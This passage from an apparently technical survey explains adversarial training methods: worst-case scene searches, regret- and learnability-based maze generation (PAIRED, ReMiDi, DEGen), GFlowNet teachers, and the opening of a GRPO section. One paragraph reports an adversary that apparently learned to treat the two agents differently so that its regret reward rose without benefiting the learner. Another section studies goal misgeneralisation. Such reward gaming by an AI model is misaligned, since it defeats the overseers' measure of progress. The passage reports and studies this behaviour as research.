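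More searching could still uncover worse scenes. Nugent and Deng prove that, under mild assumptions about continuity, their combined search eventually approaches the true worst case, but also that the largest jump can come arbitrarily late. On Chair-Full, testing networks on scenes found against other networks raised Simple-PAT's mean worst case from 0.55 to 0.87, so six million queries against each network had missed much worse scenes. The comparison between methods looks more stable than the errors. Over the last quarter of the query budget, the ratio between Simple-PAT's error and the next-best method's changed by less than 1% on every task. But all six searches treat the network as a black box, and Carlini and colleagues consider attacks that use gradients by far the most powerful. The chair and pose generators use a renderer that supports gradients, so a partly gradient-based attack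 may be feasible.

The generator's design affects both training and testing. In an early version of the chair rooms, a hash of the objects' positions and sizes determined their colours, so moving a chair slightly could change its colour completely. Nearby parameters could therefore produce very different scenes, which left searches little slope to follow. On the early Chair-Simple, searches against Simple-PAT's own networks found a mean worst case of 1.13, but adding scenes found by searching against other networks raised it to 3.11. Simple-PAT was no better than the tilted loss there, and on the early pose task it had no significant advantage over any baseline. Nugent and Deng then made the parameters vary more smoothly, and the results above come from the revised generators. Generators written for other purposes may be harder to search, which would weaken the adversary and make its failures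 harder to notice.

### One parameter space for training and testing

Training and evaluation use the same generator and parameter ranges, so the evaluation covers one kind of distribution shift, a change in how often each scene occurs. If rooms with low light or awkward camera angles became common, the learner's expected error would still be at most $W(\theta)$, although the searches can only find a lower bound on $W(\theta)$. This upper bound does not cover new furniture, materials or cameras, or real photographs. Nugent and Deng leave transfer to the real world to future work. Khirodkar and Kitani's tests on real images measured only average performance, so neither study shows whether training on the worst synthetic scenes reduces the worst failures on real ones.

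Nugent and Deng also ran the search on large pretrained models that had never trained on their scenes. SAM 3D Body, which estimates human poses, had a median joint error of 68 mm and a worst case of 1,020 mm after 100,000 queries. On each chair task, the worst case for SAM 3, a segmentation model, was more than 270 times its median. *LychSim* (2026) similarly uses a learned policy to move the camera around a simulated object until the segmentation model Segment Anything fails. These searches find weaknesses in models built for real images, but neither project reports retraining the models on the failures and checking whether performance on photographs improves.

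## Generating mazes: from lowest score to greatest regret

Nugent and Deng wrote their generators to rule out impossible scenes. An adversary that builds mazes has more freedom. If its reward rises as the learner's score falls, it can wall off the goal, which takes only two blocks when the goal is in a corner. The learner then scores zero whatever it does, so it can't tell which moves to repeat and learns nothing.

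In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this failure and proposed a different reward. In the general problem, which they call unsupervised environment design, a designer supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses those settings while the learner trains. One complete choice of settings is called a level. Domain randomisation and Khirodkar and Kitani's older approach, which rewards the adversary for the learner's loss, are both examples of unsupervised environment design.

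The mazes are grids of 13 by 13 squares inside a border. The adversary places the learner, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The learner sees only a five-by-five patch of squares. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, minus a penalty of up to 0.9 for the time taken, and nothing if time runs out.

### A second agent in the same maze

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), the method of Dennis and colleagues, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the learner. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the learner's. This difference is an estimate of regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's score. With made-up scores for three mazes, the two rewards compare as follows:

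| Maze | Learner's score | Antagonist's score | Adversary's reward for a low score | Adversary's reward for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for low scores does best with the impossible maze, while one rewarded for regret does best with the hard maze. Once the learner also scores 0.7 on the hard maze, the regret-seeking adversary has to find another maze.

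The time penalty makes difficulty rise gradually. Suppose the learner fails two mazes, a short one on which the antagonist scores 0.9 and a long one on which it scores 0.6. The short maze gives the adversary a higher reward, so the adversary favours it until the learner can solve it. Dennis and colleagues argue that the highest regret generally comes from the easiest maze the learner can't yet solve.

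Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the learner's mean score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise regret, and the learner to lower it.

Using the antagonist's best attempt matters when both agents solve a maze only half the time. The difference between their mean scores would be zero, even though the maze is solvable and the learner could do better.

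The adversary also has to produce some solvable mazes by chance at the start, because impossible ones give it no reward to learn from. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that filled in all 169 squares in order. The solved mazes had an average path length of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the adversary placed objects one at a time. They suspect that the square-filling adversary's random early mazes were mostly impossible.

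A second agent also gives the adversary a new way to cheat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an adversary that apparently learned to tell the agents apart. It pushed the learner noticeably harder and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap in scores without giving the learner anything useful to practise. This can't happen in the robot experiment of Dennis and colleagues, described below, because both agents get the same forces.

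### What the two theorems assume

Let $U_z(\pi)$ be the expected score of a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) on level $z$. Minimax regret, a decision rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{z}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}U_z(\pi')-U_z(\pi)\Big]$$

The first theorem shows that any minimax regret policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, provided that some single policy does. It also assumes that every score counts as either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the range of scores within either class.

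Two examples from Dennis and colleagues show why the other rules lack this property. In the first, one policy scores 100 on a solvable level and −1 on an impossible one, while another scores 0 on both. Maximising the worst score selects the second policy, which never succeeds. In the other example, one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, which counts as success, while each of its rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. Maximising the average score selects a rival, which averages 80 but fails a solvable level. Minimax regret selects the policy that scores 75 throughout, because its regret is never above 25.

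The maze experiments don't satisfy the theorem's assumption about scores. Failures score 0 and successes can score from 0.1 to 1, so the gap between a failure and the lowest success is 0.1, while successes can differ by up to 0.9. A minimax regret policy could therefore fail a maze on which even the best score is low, if this helped it finish another maze faster.

The second theorem connects the rule to PAIRED. It assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, where none of the three players can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. It also assumes coordination, meaning that the adversary and the antagonist can't gain by changing together. Under both assumptions, the learner's policy minimises worst-case regret. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player in a zero-sum game against the learner and applies the minimax theorem.

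Without coordination, an equilibrium can be useless. If both agents stand still in every maze and the adversary builds only impossible mazes, neither agent gains by moving, and the adversary gains nothing by building a solvable maze because the antagonist wouldn't solve it. Dennis and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, but here that means only that both score zero. They also tested variants that broke the coordination, such as letting whichever agent was currently better serve as the antagonist. These did worse on unseen mazes than the original method, but still better than training on random mazes or with an adversary rewarded for low scores.

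Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that reaching one is difficult because the levels determine what the learner experiences and the learner's behaviour determines which levels come next, so both keep changing.

### Unseen mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by hand, with five training runs per method and ten trials per run. All methods did well when only the number of blocks changed, although the adversary paid for low scores was clearly worse with 50 blocks. The differences were larger on two mazes with long routes:

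| Training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary paid for low scores | 10% | 0% |
| Random mazes | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED was the only method whose training mazes kept getting longer, and these mazes eventually contained corridors much like those in the tests. It still succeeded in only nine of 50 trials (18%).

They also trained a simulated hopping robot while an adversary applied extra forces to its joints. The forces were initially limited to a tenth of the robot's own strength, and the limit rose to the robot's full strength over 300 rounds. After that, the adversary rewarded for low scores drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it performed better with unfamiliar mass and friction. The older reward can therefore work for a while if the adversary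 is carefully limited, but this requires knowing what limit to set.

Most later methods replaced the learned generator with a search through random levels. Prioritised level replay (2021) scores random levels by estimated regret, stores the highest-scoring ones and trains on them repeatedly, so the scoring rule and the stored list act as the adversary. ACCEL (2022) also makes small random changes to stored levels.

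### Rare levels that reveal the wrong goal

Regret has a further advantage when the training levels contain a shortcut. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so the mouse can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese. It will then go to the corner just as skilfully after the cheese has moved.

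Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes but 90% of mazes in use, and that ignoring it loses the mouse 0.8 points in each of those. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses only 0.008 points on average in training but 0.72 in use. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can therefore produce this mouse. Stopping within 0.01 of the lowest worst-case regret would rule it out, because an adversary rewarded for regret would show the mouse only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where its regret is 0.8.

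Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case regret has an expected score within $\varepsilon$ of the best on any distribution over the available levels. The basic version assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, that the adversary can generate the rare levels, and that the reward is correct on those levels. They also show that maximising the worst score doesn't give this guarantee when the best possible score on some levels is low. In their grid-world experiments, training on random levels produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. Regret-based methods produced such agents less often, but they didn't always find a minimax regret policy.

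### When the highest regret can't fall

Subtracting the best achievable score removes the adversary's reward for generating impossible levels, but it leaves another kind of irreducible loss. Regret compares the learner with a policy that is optimal for one particular level. If the learner can't tell two levels apart, it may be unable to match the best policy for each.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the learner. The goal is at the left end in one and the right end in the other. Choosing the correct end scores 1 and the wrong end −1. A learner that goes left with probability $p$ has a regret of $2(1-p)$ in the first maze and $2p$ in the second. The larger of the two is lowest at $p=0.5$, where both equal 1. In ordinary mazes with scores between 0 and 0.9, regret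 can't exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, although the learner has nothing left to learn there. A learner that fails every ordinary maze can still satisfy the minimax regret objective.

Their remedy is to solve the game repeatedly. After the first solution, the algorithm fixes the learner's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary used. It then removes those levels and solves the minimax regret game on the rest. The fixed behaviour preserves the original bound on regret, and Beukman and colleagues prove that each repetition lowers the worst regret on the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. The learner may still fall short of the best possible result on the remaining levels, because it can't change its behaviour in situations they share with the earlier ones.

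The full procedure continues until every level has been used, which is impractical. The ReMiDi algorithm instead runs a small number of repetitions, for example four, each of fixed length. It rejects a level if the learner's whole attempt there would look the same as on some earlier level. It also requires knowing which observations are possible on each level. This is easy to calculate in small test environments but often impossible elsewhere.

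The experiments compared ReMiDi with prioritised level replay in several settings built to cause stagnation. When T-mazes were available, replay trained almost exclusively on them and solved fewer ordinary mazes than ReMiDi did. In another task, the learner had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, and the adversary could hide the answer, but doing so multiplied the reward by ten. Random guessing has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret is at most 2 when it is visible, so replay hardly ever trained with the answer visible. Both methods found hidden answers at the chance rate of about 1.6%, but when the answer was visible, ReMiDi was always right and replay failed.

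In the robot task, the adversary could replace walking with a guess at a hidden action. The scores for walking were:

| Simulated robot | Replay by regret | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These experiments show that stagnation can happen, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, where a single policy could often do well on every level. Stagnation can also be milder when the regret estimate is inaccurate, because the adversary then chooses the levels with the highest true regret less reliably, so better estimates could make the problem worse.

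### Learnability instead of regret

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible score on each level, which is unknown in most tasks. Two common estimates use a value network, which predicts the learner's future score from its current position. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the learner did better than predicted, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) subtracts the predicted score from the highest score the learner has achieved on the level.

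MaxMC can miss the high-regret mazes it is meant to find. If the learner has never solved a solvable maze, the learner's highest score there is 0. If the predicted score is 0.3, MaxMC estimates the regret as −0.3, although the true regret may be close to 1.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined both estimates in JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation task. They collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC was slightly correlated with the success rate and uncorrelated with learnability. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to levels the learner had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value network is the cause, since predicting a score is hard for a robot that sees little of its surroundings.

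Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the learner's success rate on a level. The first factor is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the second is the remaining room for improvement. If success scores 1 and failure 0, learnability and regret on a solvable level are:

| Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The two measures give nearly the same score to levels that the learner has almost mastered, but completely different scores to levels that it never solves. Learnability is zero both for an impossible maze and for a solvable one that is still too hard. Using it therefore doesn't require knowing which mazes are solvable, but the worst-case guarantee no longer holds. If a learner always solves half of the mazes and always fails the other half, every maze has a learnability of zero, even if all of them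 are solvable.

Sampling for Learnability, the method of Rutherford and colleagues, periodically tests the learner on random levels and stores those with the highest $p(1-p)$. By default, it tests 5,000 levels, keeps 1,000, and for the next 50 updates trains the learner half on these and half on new random levels. The extra testing is practical only if the simulator is fast.

Rutherford and colleagues also changed the evaluation, because tests on a few hand-designed mazes depend on the designer's choices and don't measure the worst case. Their method applies CVaR to testing rather than training. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on every level, and selected the fraction $\alpha$ of levels with the lowest success rates. Some levels would have been in this group only through bad luck, so they ran the agent again on the selected levels and reported the new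 success rate.

On single-robot JaxNav, every method had similar average success across sampled levels, but Sampling for Learnability did better on the worst levels over a wide range of $\alpha$. In ordinary mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed tests, but Sampling for Learnability did significantly better on the worst sampled levels. It also beat the regret-based methods with several robots, and beat replay on grid worlds with varying rules. The same random generator produced the worst levels and the training levels, so testing on the worst levels covers a change in how often each level occurs, but no new kinds of level.

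A further test supports regret as an objective. When Rutherford and colleagues sampled only solvable levels and scored them by $1-p$, which is then close to true regret, the results matched those of Sampling for Learnability. The same score performed badly when impossible levels were included, because $1-p$ is then just the failure rate and the adversary again earns its reward from impossible mazes. The researchers' criticism therefore applies to the estimates of regret in use rather than to regret itself. Their version of learnability is also limited to tasks with fixed dynamics that end in success or failure.

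### Replies in favour of better regret estimates

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, keep regret as the objective but estimate it differently. Let $V(s)$ be the current learner's expected score from state $s$, $r_k$ the reward at step $k$, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. In an environment without randomness,

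$$\text{regret}\ \ge\ \max_{t}\Big[\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k r_k+\gamma^t V(s_t)\Big]-V(s_0)$$

Suppose the learner starts with an expected score of 0.4, reaches a junction from which it scores 0.8 on average, then takes a wrong turn and fails. Another policy could follow the same path to the junction and continue as the learner usually does from there. Ignoring the discount, that policy would average 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.4. The actual estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), makes such comparisons over shorter stretches of the attempt and averages them.

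The bound needs exact values, and a value network that overestimates them could give an impossible maze a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved. The drawback is that a solvable maze the learner always fails also gets no weight, just as under learnability.

Their second change is to the generator. PAIRED's adversary builds a whole maze before it gets any reward, which makes it hard to work out which choices affected the reward. DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation) fills in squares only when the learner is about to see them, and rewards each choice with the regret estimated over the learner's next few steps. It also avoids generating parts of the maze that the learner never sees.

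Mead and colleagues tested the methods on plain mazes and on mazes where the learner had to fetch a key to unlock a door. Few random mazes require the key, since there is usually a way around the door. The mean solve rates on eight unseen mazes, over eight training runs, were:

| Method | Plain mazes | Key mazes, 13×13 training | Key mazes, 17×17 training | Key mazes, 21×21 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
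| Random levels | 76% | 52% | – | – |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | – | – |
| Replay with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – | – |
| Replay with MNA | 92% | 84% | 77% | 43% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 78% | 80% |

A better estimate helped most when useful levels were rare, raising replay from 29% to 84% on the key mazes. How the generator built mazes also mattered, since one that used MNA but built the whole maze in advance reached only 34% on plain mazes and 8% on key mazes. DEGen's lead over replay with MNA was within the margin of error on plain mazes and almost disappeared with 17×17 training levels, but it was large with 21×21 levels. DEGen also took about 26 hours to train, compared with 7 for replay, because each method got the same number of updates rather than the same training time.

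Random levels did far better here than in 2020. Agents trained on them solved a labyrinth in 51% of attempts and a standard maze in 99%, whereas Dennis and colleagues had reported 0% on both of their difficult mazes. The newer training setup differs in many ways, including running 256 parallel copies of the environment instead of 30, so more training is a likely explanation. As with group DRO, part of the adversary's original advantage came from a weak baseline.

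ACCEL with MaxMC, not MNA, did best in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are hard. ACCEL with MaxMC solved 16 of 20 test puzzles at least some of the time, while Sampling for Learnability solved only two and rarely solved those.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also keeps regret, but adds to positive value loss the error of a model that predicts what the learner will observe next. It also raises a level's priority if training on that level was followed by lower estimated regret on other levels. With the same number of updates as ACCEL, the method took 6% longer and solved 22% more unseen mazes, in relative terms. Prediction error could be misleading in environments with random events, where it stays high however long the learner trains.

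### Replies that replace regret

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, object that high regret often picks out levels beyond the learner's current ability. They score a level by how far one trial update on it moves the learner's parameters. If the update follows the gradient exactly with step size $a$, the improvement on that level is approximately

$$\nabla J\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}})=\frac{1}{a}\,\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

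where $J$ is the learner's expected score on the level. Real updates are noisy, and noise moves the parameters too, so Yuan and colleagues present the derivation only as motivation. On unseen mazes, the mean over the middle half of their results was 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the strongest earlier method. The score could still be fooled by the two T-mazes. An update on one makes the learner go left more often and an update on the other makes it go right, so each moves the parameters although together they achieve nothing.

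Learnability shows the same weakness more clearly. A learner that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so these mazes keep the highest possible learnability, 0.25, throughout training. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* and suggest also measuring how quickly the success rate changes, since a learner would make no progress on a level decided by chance.

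Mitsides and colleagues' own system uses learnability to choose which stored levels a language model rewrites into new ones. It trains agents for Craftax, a survival game with a long sequence of skills to master. Its agents had a mean score of 48.55 in unseen worlds. The strongest alternative, the same learner trained on ordinary random worlds, scored 41.59. Neither replay nor Sampling for Learnability beat that baseline, although both could choose only the terrain, not the rules or starting equipment. When Mitsides and colleagues picked the levels to rewrite at random, their system's mean score fell only to 46.44, but success against one of the late opponents dropped from 14.7% to 0.6%.

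## A teacher that samples where a generative model is wrong

Regret in mazes is hard to measure because the best achievable score on a level is usually unknown. Some tasks, such as learning to sample, avoid this problem because the lowest achievable loss is zero on every example. In *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) reward an adversary directly for the learner's loss on this task.

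The learner's task is to produce objects, such as molecules, with probability proportional to a score that a program can compute for each one. There are far too many molecules to list, so exact sampling is infeasible. Chemists want a varied set of good candidates because the best-scoring one may have side effects or be impossible to make. A learner that finds one cluster of good molecules and misses the others has failed, even if everything it produces scores well. Researchers call these clusters modes, and finding all of them mode coverage.

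A learner that trains only on its own samples gets no signal about clusters it never reaches. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (Malek, Sharma and Lahlou, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of 100 states. At each state, the learner chooses whether to stop or move on. Stopping at the first or last state scores 101, and stopping anywhere else scores 1. The learner initially stops half the time at every state, so it rarely gets far. It soon finds the high score at the first state and stops there even more often. The learner took about 190,000 attempts to discover the last state.

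### The mismatch that serves as loss

A generative flow network (GFlowNet), a kind of model that Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds an object step by step, for example by adding fragments to a molecule. Let $R(x)$ be the score of object $x$, $P_F(\tau)$ the probability that the learner follows the construction route $\tau$, and $Z$ its running estimate of the sum of all scores. Several routes can lead to the same object, so a second set of probabilities, $P_B(\tau\mid x)$, divides the object's score among them. The mismatch on a route is

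$$\delta(\tau)=\log\big[R(x)\,P_B(\tau\mid x)\big]-\log\big[Z\,P_F(\tau)\big]$$

and the loss is $\delta^2$. If only one route leads to $x$, the mismatch is the logarithm of the correct probability divided by the learner's probability, provided that $Z$ is accurate. A positive mismatch means that the learner produces the object too rarely.

If the loss is zero on every route, the learner samples exactly in proportion to the score. This target doesn't depend on how often each object appears in training, so an adversary can change the training samples without changing the target.

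### Three steps to the teacher's reward

The adversary, which Kim and colleagues call the teacher, is a second GFlowNet that builds the same kinds of object. Its reward starts from the logarithm of the learner's loss. The second step multiplies the loss by $1+C$ wherever the learner samples too little, with $C=19$, and adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to keep the logarithm finite. The third adds a term for the object's own score:

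$$\log R_{\text{teacher}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim P_B(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\log\big(\varepsilon+(1+C\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\tau)>0])\,\delta(\tau)^2\big)\Big]+\alpha\log R(x)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In practice, one random route per object is enough to estimate the average.

Suppose that all scores add up to 100, each object has a single route, and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The table follows three objects through the steps, with $\alpha=0.5$:

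| Object | Score | Correct share | Learner's share | Squared mismatch | With extra weight | With score term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 10 | 10% | 1% | 5.3 | 106 | 335 |
| Oversampled | 1 | 1% | 10% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Nearly worthless | 0.00000001 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million | 84.8 | 84.8 | 0.008 |

The first two objects have the same loss, but the teacher gets 63 times as much reward for the missed one. The third object shows why the score term can matter. It has the largest squared mismatch of the three, even though the learner almost never produces it and getting it wrong has no important effect.

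The teacher is a GFlowNet, so it learns to sample in proportion to its reward rather than maximize it. This spreads its samples over all the learner's weaknesses, whereas the simulator adversary of Khirodkar and Kitani could end up choosing one setting almost every time. Kim and colleagues show that a stationary point exists where the learner samples perfectly and the teacher samples in proportion to $R(x)^\alpha$, but they don't prove that training reaches it.

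### Mixing the teacher's samples with others

In each round, the algorithm takes a batch from the learner, the teacher or a store of earlier objects, and trains both networks on it. The ratio of learner, teacher and stored samples was 1:1:0 on synthetic grids, 3:1:2 for diffusion samplers and 2:1:3 for molecules and biological sequences. The learner's samples keep it accurate on what it already produces.

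The store uses prioritised replay, much as in the mazes, where the priority is either the object's score or the learner's loss. Replay can revisit only objects already sampled, but the teacher may generalise from one weakness to similar objects that neither network has produced.

The teacher's reward keeps changing as the learner improves, much as the objective for CMA-ES does in the scene searches. An optional local search helps the teacher keep up. It undoes part of an object's construction, for example the last half, and rebuilds it with the teacher's policy. In the simplest version, it keeps the new object if its reward is higher.

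### Grids, diffusion samplers and molecules

On the synthetic grids, the learner starts in one corner and can increase one coordinate at a time or stop. The best cells score about 2 and lie in separate clusters behind walls that score only 0.00001. A region in the middle scores 0.1 and tempts the learner to stop there. Kim and colleagues count every top-scoring cell as a mode, so each cluster contains many. The distance in the table is the total difference between the learned and target probabilities, from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap:

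| Source of training samples | 256×256 grid: modes found, of 2,601 | Distance | Four-dimensional grid: modes found, of 1,296 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner only | 734 | 1.14 | 17 | 1.70 |
| Learner with a bonus for novelty | 1,045 | 1.02 | 25 | 1.74 |
| Replay by score | 2,165 | 1.02 | 120 | 1.72 |
| Replay by loss | 2,055 | 1.12 | 47 | 1.71 |
| Teacher | 2,453 | 0.62 | 247 | 1.70 |

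Replay by loss prioritised stored objects by the teacher's reward, so the comparison between the last two rows supports the claim that a trained teacher can find objects beyond those already stored. But on the four-dimensional grid, which has about a million endpoints, the teacher still missed four fifths of the modes, and the learned distribution was no closer to the target than without the teacher. A model can find a mode and still sample it at the wrong rate. The two-dimensional grid is also a purely artificial challenge, because the 96,000 score calculations allowed were enough to score all 65,535 endpoints.

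The diffusion experiments use two continuous targets. One has 25 clusters in two dimensions. The other, Manywell, combines 16 distributions with two clusters each, which gives 65,536 clusters in 32 dimensions. The learner starts at zero and takes 100 small random steps whose direction it learns to control. Kim and colleagues measure coverage with an upper bound on the logarithm of the total score, computed from samples of the true target. The bound rises far above the true value when the learner gives some of those samples very little probability.

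| Source of training samples | 25 clusters (true value 0) | Manywell (true value 164.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner only | 18.3 | 427.9 |
| With replay by score | 12.1 | 379.6 |
| With replay by loss | 1.8 | 210.4 |
| With teacher and replay by loss | 0.1 | 165.8 |

This is the strongest evidence for the teacher, because the learner here came close to matching the whole target. A local search that uses the gradient of the score lowered replay's Manywell result from 210.4 to 169.0, still slightly worse than the teacher's result without any gradient. The teacher had some extra guidance in these experiments, since it trained only on points that scored higher than 90% of the untrained learner's samples.

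The four biochemical tasks involved DNA sequences of 8 letters and RNA sequences of 14. In all four, training with both replay and the teacher found more modes than training on the learner's own samples. For DNA, the teacher improved coverage, but replay alone was about as good on a measure that uses only the learner's own samples. The teacher's advantage was clearest on the RNA task, which has the largest search space, about 268 million possible sequences.

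In ablations, the extra weight for undersampling hardly mattered. Without it ($C=0$), the learner found 2,469 modes on the two-dimensional grid, slightly more than with $C=19$, though the distance rose from 0.62 to 0.69. The score term matters more, and its effect depends on the task. All the grid results above use $\alpha=0$. With $\alpha=0.5$, the number of modes found on the four-dimensional grid fell from 247 to 86, fewer than the 120 found with replay by score. A likely reason is that the term steers the teacher away from the low-scoring regions between clusters. On the DNA task, $\alpha=0.5$ was clearly better than 0, and for diffusion sampling the two were nearly equal.

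### When every loss can reach zero

Rewarding an adversary for raw loss is safer here than in classification because there is no irreducible loss for it to seek out. Each object's score is a fixed number that the program can calculate exactly, and an ideal learner matches all the scores at once. Raw loss therefore equals excess loss, and the teacher needs no reference model.

This stops being true if the score is noisy. Suppose a laboratory measures each score and the logarithm of the result varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average squared mismatch then can't fall below 0.25, and the teacher would favour the objects with the most erratic measurements. A limited network can cause a similar problem. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) points out that the chosen network may be unable to represent any exact solution, particularly when the objects are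 graphs. Some of its loss would then remain however long it trained.

An exact score may still predict real-world results poorly. In the biochemical tasks, the score comes from another model's prediction, such as how strongly a molecule binds to an enzyme, so a learner with zero loss would reproduce that model's errors.

The experiments also measure coverage of one fixed target, with the same score function in training and testing, so they provide no evidence about distribution shift. If the score changed, a perfectly trained learner would keep sampling in proportion to the old score.

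### Other ways to explore since then

Malek and colleagues simplified the teacher's reward to the score plus a multiple of the loss. On three grids, their version came slightly closer to the target than the original, but the differences were within the error bars. They report that the original often became numerically unstable when they changed its settings. All methods behaved alike on the grids once they had found every mode, so the extra network could be dropped at that point to save computation. In a harder test, the learner had to generate balanced sequences of brackets. Among 16,000 samples of length 40, their method produced 7,746 different valid sequences, compared with 89 for a learner trained on its own samples. At length 24, the learner trained on its own samples did better, with 15,309 against 7,770.

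A teacher that is also rewarded for high scores can waste samples on objects that the learner already handles well. *Avoid What You Know* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) restricts the explorer to objects that the learner samples far too rarely. Several of the paper's experiments use a threshold of 0.2, so an object qualifies only if the learner's implied score, $Z$ times its probability of producing the object, is below a fifth of the true score. The missed object in the table qualifies, because its implied score is 1 and its true score is 10. If its implied score were 3, the explorer would not target it, and the learner would have to correct the remaining error from its own samples. The method converged faster than the original teacher on a small grid and found about ten times as many promising antimicrobial peptides as the competing methods.

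In *Boosted GFlowNets*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025) use no teacher. They train one sampler, freeze it, and train the next on the part of the score that the first missed. They explain that a neglected region contributes very little to the usual training signal. If it supplies one training sample in 10,000 and has a loss of 5, it adds only 0.0005 to the average. Subtracting the score already covered pushes the next sampler toward regions the first missed. On one two-dimensional target, a second sampler cut the distance to the target by about four fifths, but the paper doesn't compare the method with a teacher. For diffusion samplers, *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) reports further improvements from choosing training routes with Monte Carlo methods.

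More exploration doesn't always produce a better sampler. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) compared five ways of choosing training samples on problems small enough to calculate every error exactly. In one problem, 82% of the objects had the same negligible score. A learner trained with some uniformly random objects mixed in saw 99.7% of the acceptable candidates during training, yet it learned to produce fewer of them than a learner with replay that saw only 38.5%. Most of the random samples were objects with the negligible score. On this problem, replay, which only revisits objects the learner has already found, worked better than adding new objects, which a teacher also does.

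Another drawback of the teacher is the extra computation it requires. On the grids, Kim and colleagues gave each method the same number of score calculations. This comparison is fair when scoring is slow, but it leaves out the time spent training a second network. They acknowledge the extra computation and expect that in much larger spaces the teacher could itself get stuck on a few modes. According to da Silva and colleagues, adding networks to explore makes each training step take several times as much computation. They instead divide the objects into groups, for example by size, and train one shared network to sample from each group separately. On a simple chain, a sampler trained without the groups needed more than three times as many steps to match this method, and in their timing tests each step took about as long for both.

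## Language models: weighting hard prompts and writing new problems

After pretraining, developers can also train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, usually in mathematics or programming. They use reinforcement learning to make correct answers more likely. An adversary can give more weight to prompts the model often gets wrong, reword them, or write new problems.

### How GRPO compares answers

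Much of this work builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a program gives each one a reward $r_j$. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by comparing answers to the same prompt:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

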